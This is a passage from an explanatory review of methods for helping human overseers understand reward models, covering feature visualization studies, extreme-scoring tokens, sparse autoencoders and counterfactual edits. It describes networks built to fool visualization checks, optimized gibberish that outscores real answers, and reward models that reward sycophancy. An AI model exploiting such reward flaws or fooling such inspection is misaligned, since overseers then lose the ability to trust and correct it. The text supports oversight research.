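| Choose between two photographs, 10 people | 82% | 92% |
| Same test, 23 people | 72% | 91% |
| Same test, one reference image | 64% | 73% |
| Choose between two covered patches | 68% | 66–67% |

The generated images were expected to be most useful for helping people learn about causes. On that question they no longer did worse than photographs, but they did not do clearly better, even though photographs contain misleading correlations.

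*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

By this measure, the generated images added about 8 points in the patch test, compared with roughly 30 in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues. Participants without reference images beat chance in the patch test because common sense helps, since always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden is correct 63% of the time. A test of reward model examples would also need a group of participants who see no examples, to measure how well people do using only their own taste.

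### Harder questions and newer networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for nine image models, with more than 1,900 people recruited online. Photographs helped people more than generated images did for every model. One of the nine had been trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. Generated images helped more for this model than for its ordinary counterpart, but photographs still helped far more. Newer and larger models were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the network from almost a decade earlier that Borowski and colleagues had used.

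Zimmermann and colleagues then made the questions slightly harder for two of the models by taking the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very ends of the range. Accuracy fell close to chance with generated images and also dropped sharply with photographs. The participants had learned to recognise the most extreme cases, but little of this carried over to photographs that were still near the extremes. An overseer who has studied only the highest-scoring clips may likewise be unable to say how a reward model scores behaviour that is merely good.

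Some of the accuracy in these tests may not reflect understanding of the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another. People could still use the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer. The two models had scored 83% and 80% in the 2023 study. Those scores are about 23 and 27 points above the new baselines, so the second model ranks higher by this measure.

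A person shown low-reward examples could compare two new clips, reject the one that resembles those examples, and be right every time without any idea of what the model rewards. Asking people to describe the rewarded behaviour in their own words would show whether they understood it.

Colin and colleagues use a test of that kind, along with one in which people click on the part of a new photograph that they expect to activate a feature. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people on six models. Participants saw a generated image, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the study doesn't show which of these helped. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model for which their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least with one another. They did best with models whose features respond to a small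 region of the image (a rank correlation of 0.91 across the six models for the clicking test). A reward model's preference for flattery or length is spread over a whole reply, so it may be harder to spot than a preference for one phrase.

Generated images have improved since the early experiments. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until activations throughout the network have a similar distribution to those from real reference photographs, rather than pushing the target activation as high as possible. Fifty-eight people wrote down what they saw in generated images of a class, and the study scored how close their words were to the class name, with 1 meaning the same meaning. The median score for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for older methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study of another newer method, in which 174 people took a version of the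 covered-patch test. The type of generated image had a significant effect on whether they chose correctly.

The 82% from 2020 is therefore not an upper limit for generated images. But the VITAL study compared generated images only with one another, so it did not test whether they help people more than photographs do. VITAL also makes its images clear by imitating photographs, either of the class or of whatever already activates the unit. This makes it less likely to show something absent from those photographs, and finding such things is the main reason to generate examples of a reward model's flaws.

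### Images that misrepresent a unit

A clear generated image can still misrepresent what a unit does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this happens by design. They combined a unit that responds to feathers, a unit that responds to donuts, and a small detector that distinguishes photographs from generated images. The circuit passes on the feather signal when the input is a photograph, and the donut signal when it is a generated image or the noise from which the search starts. Feature visualization therefore shows a donut for a unit that, when given photographs, responds only to feathers.

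The detector was right 99.49% of the time. Installing such circuits throughout the last layer reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The researchers also used a different method to make all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly identical images, with no loss of accuracy. A dishonest developer might do something similar to a reward model, so that a search for high-reward examples finds only harmless ones. Using real examples instead would not fully prevent this, because developers can manipulate those too, as Geirhos and colleagues point out.

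Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified network. If a generated image of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. In the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations resembled those for cat photographs about as little as the activations for photographs of unrelated things did. The similarity rose only in the last third. They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, and they recommend using it to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

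Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on what anyone can infer from a function's extremes. Suppose a viewer knows which inputs give a function its highest and lowest values, and that those values are 10 and 0. The viewer can always guess 5 for a new input and be wrong by at most 5. No other way of using the two examples can guarantee a smaller error, because for any function there is another with the same extremes that behaves very differently in between. The viewer cannot even be sure whether a new input scores closer to 10 or to 0. This limit holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only increase.

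The proof is about what can be guaranteed in the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the 82% that people achieved in practice. Real networks are not worst cases, and people know a lot about what a unit might plausibly detect. But the proof does imply that one high-reward and one low-reward example can't guarantee that a reward model scores ordinary behaviour sensibly, even if both look reassuring.

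### Generated scenes that expose an agent's weaknesses

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied the idea to agents that play Atari games or drive a simulated car. They pushed up or down the agent's own value estimate, which is its estimate of total future reward. This differs from a reward model's score and can be wrong even if the reward is right. But it has an intended meaning, unlike the activation of a hidden unit, so a person can look at a scene and see that the estimate is mistaken.

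They searched for three main kinds of scene. In the first, even the best action has a low value, as with estimates of 1, 0 and 0 for three actions. In the second, even the worst action has a high value, as with 9, 8 and 7. In the third, the critical kind, one action is very good and another is very bad, as with 9, 5 and 0.

Ordinary feature visualization produced images that looked nothing like the games, so Rupprecht and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 frames of the agent playing and searched only among scenes the generator could produce. Because a standard generator tends to lose small details such as the ball in Pong, they gave extra weight to the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's decisions.

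To check the result, they let agents play from the generator's copies of the screen. In Pong, the agent scored 14 with both the copies and the real screen, but −8 with a standard generator's copies. In Q*bert, it scored 31 with the copies and 64 with the real screen. The Q*bert copies had evidently lost something the agent relied on, which a person studying scenes from that generator could not have seen either.

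In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues generated scenes in which the agent assigned a high value to a particular action. Many of the scenes for "up" showed low oxygen, as expected, since the submarine has to move up to surface. But low oxygen also appeared in the scenes for all the other actions, which suggested that the agent had not learned to surface. The researchers then watched it play and found it died mainly from suffocation. They acknowledge that someone could have found this in the 10,000 recorded frames, but say reviewing a handful of generated scenes was much easier.

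In the driving experiment, the researchers trained an agent among pedestrians who crossed only when it was safe. They then generated 16 scenes in which the agent expected a low return. The scenes contained traffic lights, junctions and other cars, but none showed the agent's car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent did not recognise this danger. When they placed it among pedestrians who stepped out while looking at their phones, the agent ran the pedestrians over.

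The conclusion was correct, but the evidence from the scenes was weaker than it seems. The method trains the generator on what the agent has encountered, which in this case was only careful pedestrians. The generator may have been unable to produce a scene with an imminent collision, whatever value the agent would have given it, so only the second environment could settle the matter.

Only the researchers read these scenes, and they knew how they had trained the agent. They did not test whether someone without that knowledge would notice the missing collisions. Something missing is probably much harder to notice than something strange in the picture, like the submarine that is nearly out of air.

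*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes training an image generator to optimize the scores of a reward model. With longer training, the generator began adding people to scenes whose prompts had not mentioned any, and drifted towards an anime style unless the prompt asked for realism. Meanwhile, a separate measure of quality stopped improving or got worse. The images made it easy to see, at least for the researchers, that the reward model gave higher scores to human figures and illustration. However, these images appeared only after the researchers had trained a generator on the scores.

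### Real examples as the baseline

The simplest way to inspect a chatbot's reward model is to score a large collection of existing replies and read those at the top and bottom. This requires no search or realism penalty, and every reply is one that a person or a chatbot wrote. In the experiments with images, showing people the real images with the most extreme scores worked at least as well as the generated images it was tested against. Anyone who claims that generated examples help overseers should therefore show that they help more than the most extreme real ones.

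A collection of replies may not contain any examples of a reward model's flaw. If the model overrates a kind of reply that turns up once in a million, there is about a 90% chance that a collection of 100,000 replies has no example of it. The exploitable patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied were almost as rare in an unmodified model's replies. A search that follows the reward model's score can find such replies without waiting for them to occur.

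The image experiments can't refute this reply, because they tested people on photographs from the same dataset as the real examples, which were therefore bound to be a good guide. The experiments also treated a network's response to unnatural inputs as a distraction from its normal behaviour. With a reward model, that response can be the problem itself, since training may lead a system to produce outputs unlike anything in the collection of real examples.

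However, a generated example isn't necessarily different in a useful way from the images already in the collection. Rupprecht and colleagues report that 73% of their generated scenes differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of the pixels, but rearranging familiar cars and buildings would be enough for that. The missing collisions suggest that new pictures do not always contain new situations.

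A fair experiment would use a reward model with a flaw that the collection doesn't contain, and give some participants the most extreme real examples, others the generated ones, and the rest no examples. It should measure debugging utility as well as prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines debugging utility as the probability that a person fixes an error with the explanation minus the probability without it. None of the human experiments with images measured this, although researchers have run other tests in which people look for a planted flaw.

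An overseer can use both kinds of example. In the 2021 experiment, a mixture of photographs and generated images was no better than either alone, but Zimmermann and colleagues did not select the generated images to show anything the photographs lacked. With a reward model, the overseer could read the highest-scoring real replies first, then only the generated replies that score higher. If those are longer and more flattering than anything in the collection, training might push the system toward such replies, and the overseer can check whether replies improve or get worse as they become longer and more flattering.

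## The highest- and lowest-scoring text in language reward models

A collection of replies can lack an example that would expose a flaw, but when replies are very short, a program can score every possible one. Language models read text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. In 2025, Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

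Nine of the ten reward models ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Their developers built them on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, and both include emoji, fragments of computer code and words in many languages. Scoring every token is certain to find the highest-scoring one, whereas a gradient-based search can stop at an answer that is good but not the best.

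### Two lists from one developer

Christian and colleagues show the highest- and lowest-scoring text for two small reward models from the same developer, one built on Gemma and one on Llama.

| | Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | Llama-based, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring tokens | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "Wonder", "HOPE", "bliss" | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination", "Opportunity" |
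| Lowest-scoring tokens | Words for murder and sexual violence, "Hitler", profanity, several slurs, "ransomware", "pathologist" | Mostly code fragments such as ".assertFalse", with "jihadists" and two words for gay people |
| Range of scores | 4.6 to −9.6 | 3.4 to −11.4 |

The writer John Koenig invented the word "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Gemma-based model also scores "miraculous" above "miracle", although only the noun is a grammatical answer. Christian and colleagues see warmth and mutual dependence in the Gemma-based list and a more individualistic, active picture of value in the Llama-based one. They attribute the violent words at the bottom of the Gemma-based list to training for harmlessness, and the code at the bottom of the Llama-based list to training for helpfulness.

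Some of the other lists are harder to interpret. In one Llama-based model, the second-highest-scoring token is an end-of-text marker, and "InterruptedException", a programming term, is in the top twenty. The reward model that ranked second on the leaderboard has "airlines", "semesters" and "glanced" among its lowest-scoring tokens, and it is hard to tell from these what the model penalizes.

The researchers interpreted all of these lists themselves. They did not ask anyone else to describe what a model rewards or to predict which of two new words it would score higher, so there is no measure of how well an overseer would do at either task with the same lists.

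### Agreement with other models and with people

Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 items, such as "Sliced bread" and "Freedom of the press". The researchers had each reward model score the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever.

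Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs of items they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between one reward model and another was 0.55, so if there are no ties, they order about 78% of pairs the same way. The average between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, which means they order about 65% of pairs the same way, and it ranged from 0.22 to 0.39 across the ten models. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, one put "Sports bra" first, and another put *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first, which is a book about mathematics and minds.

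A low τ does not by itself show that a reward model is wrong. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank across the models was 320th. That may only be because "which do you rank higher?" is a different question from "what is the greatest thing ever?" The visitors also saw pictures and were not a representative sample. It is harder to explain the larger gap for "Black people" in this way, since the term ranked about 203rd among the human raters and averaged 6,591st among the models.

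Agreement was weaker at the bottom. τ was 0.19 among the 100 items that people rated highest and 0.08 among the 100 they rated lowest. Both figures are bound to be lower than 0.29, because items within such a group have similar ratings and easily change order. The difference between the two figures is more informative, although some of it could be noise, since some items on the site had only six comparisons. Most of the models also placed "The Holocaust", which people ranked last, well above the bottom.

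In all ten models, most tokens get low scores and a few get much higher ones, so scores tend to differ more among good answers than among bad ones. Christian and colleagues note that this may be appropriate, since training pushes a chatbot towards high scores. But it gives an overseer less reason to trust the order of items at the bottom of a list than the order at the top. A low-reward example can show that a model penalizes violence, for instance, but probably not whether it penalizes murder more than theft.

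### Asking for the worst thing instead

Christian and colleagues repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". They looked up each word's emotional value in two dictionaries that psychologists use, one of which rates words from −5 to 5. For "greatest", scores from eight of the ten models rose more steeply with emotional value among positive words than among negative ones. For "worst", the models were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words, though only five showed this individually.

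People similarly pay more attention to attractions when choosing a holiday to book, and to drawbacks when choosing one to cancel. Christian and colleagues point out that annotators are normally asked which reply is better, never which is worse. They suggest that this could leave reward models less sensitive to differences among the harmful replies that safety training is meant to prevent.

Some text scores similarly whether the question asks for the best or the worst, so the two lists are not mirror images. "Sonder", "depends" and "impossible" score well on both questions. Code scores badly on both, and the names of ethnic, religious and sexual groups tend to as well. When the researchers added each token's two scores together, the lowest totals for the small Gemma-based model included "Germans", "Asians" and "Africans", and those for the small Llama-based model included "Muslims", "Mexicans"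 and "Republicans".

The "worst" list shows that the model marks down the names of these groups whichever question they answer. An overseer who had read only the "greatest" list might think instead that the model rates the groups as bad. Most people would want the names to score low as answers to the "worst" question, because calling any group the worst thing ever is bigoted. But a model that marks down every mention of a group could also penalize a good reply about that group's history or health. Christian and colleagues call this linguistic erasure. They suspect that it comes from training data in which the names of minority groups appear unusually often in rejected replies. They did not test for it in full replies.

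Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of the pattern, so the researchers adjusted for emotional value. The effect then remained in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". The researchers suggest that reward models retain some of this tendency from the language models they are built on, which learned to predict likely words. An overseer would have trouble seeing this in the lists, because a high score for "love" could come from its meaning or its frequency.

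### Strings that nobody would write

Developers train reward models on whole replies to ordinary requests, which are very different from one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. There are too many longer replies to score them all, since Gemma's vocabulary allows about 17 quadrillion answers of just three tokens. Christian and colleagues therefore used a search program on the small Gemma-based model. The program starts with a string of fixed length, uses the gradient to estimate which token swaps would raise the score, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Minimizing the score instead produces low-scoring strings.

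The highest-scoring single token for "greatest", "LOVE", scores 4.6. It scores 9.0 with a pair of asterisks on either side, the usual markup for bold type. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap implies that people would prefer the version with asterisks about 99% of the time. Adding the asterisks raises the score about as much as replacing a token that scores about zero with "LOVE", even though the asterisks don't change the answer.

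Longer strings are stranger than short ones. For "What is the best thing ever?", the highest-scoring result ends with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Another run started from a sensible three-sentence answer saying that the matter is subjective, and the search turned it into ungrammatical text that ends by wishing the reader "bespoke bliss". A high-scoring answer to the "worst" question opens with "PHD HERE" and closes with "This famous response WINS!" Emoji are common in the highest-scoring strings, and the lowest-scoring ones are mostly code.

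An overseer might suspect from these results that the model rewards cheerfulness, claims of expertise and boasting. The overseer can easily test the effect of boasting, for example, by adding a boast to an ordinary, grammatical answer and checking whether the score rises. If a boast raises the score only inside the garbled string, it is an artefact of the search, and a chatbot trained to write normal sentences may never exploit it. Christian and colleagues present the longer strings as a proof of concept and did not formally test such hypotheses.

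Some high-scoring strings suggest no hypothesis about what the model values. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that optimized gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers on the reward model that led a 2025 benchmark, while random gibberish scored low. An overseer who saw such a string would learn that it is unsafe to optimize against the model without limits, but not whether the model favours flattery over honesty in readable text. Any search for the highest score selects for the model's scoring errors, and here the top results can consist entirely of them.

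One remedy is to require fluent text, the counterpart of ReQueST's realism penalty. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) introduced such a search for text that activates a language model's internal features, with a term that rewards strings to which the model assigns high probability. Later evidence suggests that fluency helps readers less than expected. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) generated text to activate individual features inside Gemma 2 2B. Three raters judged the results for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched real examples). When a string activated its feature more strongly than any real text in the dataset, the raters could usually see the pattern, even though the string was gibberish. Adding a fluency penalty made no clear difference to the ratings.

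However, the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and real text that activated it, and one of them was an author of the paper. They only had to recognise a pattern they knew, which is much easier than discovering one. An internal feature is also supposed to respond to a single pattern, whereas a reward score combines many preferences, so a garbled high-reward string could satisfy several of them at once without making any of them clear.

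Searches can also expose a reward model's flaws through readable replies, which give an overseer a better chance of understanding the flaws. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that leading reward models give high scores to some low-quality replies, and that adding these replies to the training data made later reinforcement learning more stable and effective. The search looks for replies on which several reward models disagree, so it can miss a flaw that they all share. Training with this search also takes about three times as much compute as ordinary training.

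### Values inherited from the base model

The difference between a list topped by "love" and one topped by "freedom" could come from training data, methods or chance. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the base model, the language model that a developer turns into a reward model.

They used a dictionary in which psychologists have sorted words into two broad kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual goals and includes words such as "success", "freedom" and "ability". "Communion" covers relationships and includes words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers scored the dictionary's nouns with the ten reward models from the 2025 study, using 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes in wording, such as "in the world" instead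 of "ever".

On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed. The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

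These averages show a smaller difference than the contrast between "love" and "freedom" suggests. In the complete lists from 2025, some spelling of "love" came first in all four Gemma-based models and in four of the six Llama-based ones. An overseer who had read only the two lists in the table would have been right about the direction of the difference but overestimated its size.

Christian and colleagues then tested whether the values came from the base language models. If they did, Llama should be more likely than Gemma to answer with agency words even before reward-model training. They found this difference between Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text.

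They also compared the two families without a dictionary. Since reinforcement learning favours high-reward tokens, one can treat the difference between two language models as the reward that would turn one into the other. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the natural measure is log q − log p. But this is often largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

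score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

If Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 20%, the score is 0.4 × (−1.10) = −0.44, which marks "Love" as strongly associated with Gemma. A junk token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama scores only about 0.000000003, even though the logarithms of its two probabilities differ by 6.9.

To check the measure, Christian and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The measure ranked all ten words at the top. When they compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" was the most Llama-like answer, and "Love" was the most Gemma-like apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap tended to be wider for larger models.

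### How much training removes

These comparisons show that base models and reward models share a pattern. To test whether reward models get it from their base models, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and later Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B. They used the same settings and human preference data for each, so only the base model differed. Every 1,000 training steps, they saved the model and scored its whole vocabulary again.

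When the models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the first check and narrowed at the next few. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based one raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training and never closed.

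The researchers then used a different dataset and varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data reduced the gap, and around 100,000 comparisons seemed to be needed to remove most of it. But Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did, and its gap with the other two remained even at 106,000 comparisons.

A larger gap also remained in a family of published reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developer used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and it may also preserve the base model's values. The two models in the table belong to this family, so the contrast between "love" and "freedom" may be partly due to that method.

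The 2026 results also cast doubt on part of the 2025 interpretation. Christian and colleagues had attributed the violent words at the bottom of one list and the code at the bottom of the other to different training objectives. But according to the later paper, the developer trained both models on the same preference data, so the objectives were much the same and the difference more likely comes from the base models. The most natural explanation was probably wrong, even though the lists were complete and accurate and experts read them. An overseer could easily make the same kind of mistake and start editing the preference data when the cause lies elsewhere.

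Neither list would have worried an overseer who saw it alone, since both "love" and "freedom" are respectable answers. The difference became visible only when the researchers compared several models. They describe it as meaningful for chatbots trained on these reward models, but they measured the scores and did not train any chatbots, so whether it matters in practice is still open.

### Looking inside a preference model

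Another way to find out what raises a score is to look at the calculations behind it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as profanity or a web address. Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to a preference model, another name for a reward model trained on human comparisons. The model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on a public dataset of helpful and harmless replies.

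The researchers extracted about 32,000 features from each of six layers. To find which ones affected the score, they took the 2,000 pairs of replies with the largest difference in reward and estimated how removing each feature would change the score. They then removed the 300 most promising features, one at a time. For example, removing a feature that responds to "I don't know" raised one reply's score from 4.8 to 6.0.

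Next, the researchers wrote their own replies to check each interpretation. Web addresses lowered the score so much that a reply with an invented link scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Putting "Thank you. No problem!" around a correct answer raised the score. So did abandoning a correct answer and telling the user they were right, a very simple form of sycophancy. Removing the matching features usually cancelled only part of these effects, so the features did not fully explain them.

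A commenter on the study asked whether its method was necessary. The commenter suggested that someone could read replies that the model scores highly, notice that they are longer or more often contain thanks, and then add thanks to a reply to see whether its score rises. The commenter believed that AI companies already do this and had found strong flaws this way, such as the preference for length. The researchers had not compared their method with this baseline.

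The researchers replied that features help to isolate a cause. Someone who shortens a response to test the effect of length may also remove its final full stop, and the score may change for that reason. A list of the features that changed would reveal this. The argument is sensible, but it applies more to checking a hypothesis than to discovering one. The flaws the researchers describe are thanks, links, repetition and agreement with the user, which can all be seen by reading the text.

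Another commenter questioned whether the flaws would matter in normal use. Some of the test replies were unlike anything in the training data, so their low or high scores might only show that the model is unreliable on unfamiliar text. The lead researcher also considered the model weak and its training data inconsistent, and would have been surprised to find the same flaws in ChatGPT's reward model.

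Later projects use sparse autoencoders to change reward models as well as to inspect them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the features into the reward model, so that a developer can trace each score to a small number of them. *SAFER* (2025) identifies safety-related features and uses them to decide which training comparisons to alter, and *SteerRM* (2026) uses features to reduce a reward model's biases. These methods give a developer something to act on, unlike a list of high-scoring words. But a feature's usefulness depends on its label. GPT-4o wrote the labels for the reward model with built-in features, so an overseer who relies on them is trusting another model's interpretation of the examples.

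The reader's objection also applies to generated text. The asterisks around "LOVE" may be a trait that ordinary reading would miss, because few people would think of bold type as something a reward model scores highly. Nobody in these studies measured whether an overseer would spot the asterisks sooner in a generated string than in a page of real replies.

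## Counterfactual explanations of reward models

An overseer who suspects that asterisks or thanks raise a reward model's score can check with a counterfactual explanation. The overseer adds them to an ordinary reply, changes nothing else, and compares the scores of the two versions.

He and colleagues give an example with the question "Why can cattle fly?" A chatbot's muddled reply describes cattle as plant-eating mammals, implies that they have wings, and adds that they can't naturally fly. A small reward model scores it 0.3. When a language model adds "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start and changes nothing else, the score rises to 3.0. The Bradley-Terry formula translates that gap into about a 94% chance that a person would prefer the edited reply.

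A search for the highest-scoring reply to the same question could change every word. If it returned a reply that opens with a denial, explains the anatomy under bold headings, praises the question and offers more help, the overseer could not tell which of these features explained the high score. The edit isolates one reason, but only one that someone thought to test. Extreme examples are therefore better for suggesting what a reward model might value, and edits are better for checking it.

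Even the small edit about cattle changes two things, since the new sentence answers the question directly and corrects the false premise more clearly than the original did. He and colleagues attribute the gain to answering directly before giving context. They also took a better reply that opened by saying cattle can't fly and moved that statement to the end, which lowered the score from 7.1 to 5.8. The reply still contained the statement, so its position does seem to matter, but probably less than the first edit suggests.

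### Two trajectories from the same state

For an agent, the counterpart of an edited reply is a second trajectory with the same starting state but different actions. Lee and colleagues used imagined alternatives only to choose which demonstrations to show. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, propose showing both trajectories with their average rewards. In their illustration, a car that drives straight gets 4 and a car that swerves gets 2. A viewer might guess that the reward function penalizes swerving or getting close to the other lane, but can't tell which from one pair of clips.

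Wehner and colleagues tested the method in a small grid representing a burning building, where an agent rescues seven people and fights the fire. They learned a reward function from 1,000 demonstrations by a trained agent, so it estimates what that agent was pursuing, not what people approve of. A program then searched for informative pairs using a weighted sum of six criteria. They tried 30 sets of weights, and the table gives the set that worked best.

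| Criterion | What the program looks for | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward between the two paths | 0.98 |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings | 0.98 |
| Sparsity | Short paths | 0.85 |
| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and directions of change unlike those of earlier pairs | 0.58 |
| State importance | A starting point where the agent strongly favours some actions | 0.53 |
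| Realism | An alternative that scores well compared with the original | 0.30 |

Wehner and colleagues use an unusual measure of realism. They count high-scoring paths as realistic because an agent trained on the reward function would tend to take them. A high-scoring path that exploits a flaw in the reward function therefore counts as realistic, which is useful to an overseer who wants to know what training would produce.

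Wehner and colleagues used a neural network in place of a human reader. They gave it 46 measurements of each path, such as the time spent using an item, and trained it on 800 pairs to predict the average reward of a path and the difference between two paths. They then compared its predictions with the true rewards on new pairs. The correlation was highest when the network had trained on pairs from their most thorough search and lowest when it had trained on random pairs. But it was never above 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation in reward.

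The result shows that the pairs contain usable information about the reward function, but not that a person could extract it. The researchers chose the 46 measurements, so the network didn't have to identify the relevant features itself. It was also trained on far more pairs than an overseer would study, and it could adjust its estimate of every feature at once, whereas people can reason about only a few. This difference matters for the sparsity criterion, which favours short paths. It is meant to make pairs easier for people to compare, but across the 30 sets of weights it barely helped the network and sometimes hurt it. Wehner and colleagues say that their experiments don't prove that the pairs inform humans, and they used only one reward function in one environment.

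### Editing a reply along named attributes

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, apply counterfactual explanations to chatbot replies. They list 15 attributes, including harmlessness, assertiveness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in two replies that a reward model has ranked. It uses those words to rewrite the replies, making the higher-scoring one worse on that attribute and the lower-scoring one better. The reward model then scores the rewritten replies.

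Jiang and colleagues call an edit a counterfactual if it reverses the model's preference and a semifactual if it doesn't. In their example about school exams, making the preferred reply vaguer lowers its score but leaves it ahead of the other reply, while making it encourage cheating puts it behind. Together, these edits suggest that harmlessness mattered more to this preference than helpfulness did.

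In 69% of comparisons about harmlessness and 80% of those about helpfulness, the method found at least one edit to each of the two replies that reversed the preference. The figure was 33% in a third dataset, which has much longer replies. Random rewriting by GPT-4o and an older editing tool reached 26% at most.

Whether an edit reverses a preference also depends on how close the two scores were. If the replies score 2.1 and 2.0, an edit that lowers the higher score by 0.2 reverses the preference, but if the gap is 3, an edit that lowers it by 2.5 does not. Jiang and colleagues count reversals to compare how sensitive different reward models are to each attribute, so a model could look more sensitive only because its scores are closer together. An overseer should look at changes in score as well as reversals.

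The edits can show that two models agree for different reasons. Jiang and colleagues compared two reward models with the same architecture but different training data. Both preferred a reply that declined to give out details about the owner of a phone number over an intrusive one. One model switched to the intrusive reply after edits to tone, assertiveness, relevance, information or sensitivity. Of the five edits that most lowered the other model's score, only those to sensitivity and information made it switch. Its developers trained it on data about harmlessness, so it plausibly gives more weight to privacy.

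Jiang and colleagues also found an unexpected flaw. A user had asked about betting on dog fights, and the chatbot avoided answering. GPT-4o added "the hell" to the reply to make it less appropriate, but the reply's score went up. The researchers then collected 110 similar cases, in which a reply such as "What do you mean?" became "What the hell do you mean?" Three small reward models preferred the rude version in 75%, 56% and 51% of cases. Two larger ones, both high on the RewardBench leaderboard, did so in 30% and 15%.

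Here too, the only readers were the researchers, who had designed the edits, and they did not measure how often another reader would notice the flaw.

### What else a rewrite changes

Language models told to change one thing in a text usually change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) report in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected spelling mistakes, whatever it was asked to edit. If GPT-4o rewrites a misspelled film review to sound happier and the reward model's score rises, the cause may be the corrected spelling.

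The remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original state, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Both then contain the side effects. For a text that starts out with the attribute of interest, the two estimates of the attribute's effect are

single rewrite: R(original) − R(rewrite)

double rewrite: R(rewrite of the rewrite) − R(rewrite),

where R is the score. Averaging the second difference over many texts gives the estimate that Reber and colleagues recommend.

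To test the method, the researchers needed an attribute whose effect they already knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score, and added spelling mistakes only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Changing the opening back to a vowel left the score at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite, so it wrongly shows that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and correctly shows no effect. Over the whole dataset, the error in the single-rewrite estimate grew as the researchers added more mistakes, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

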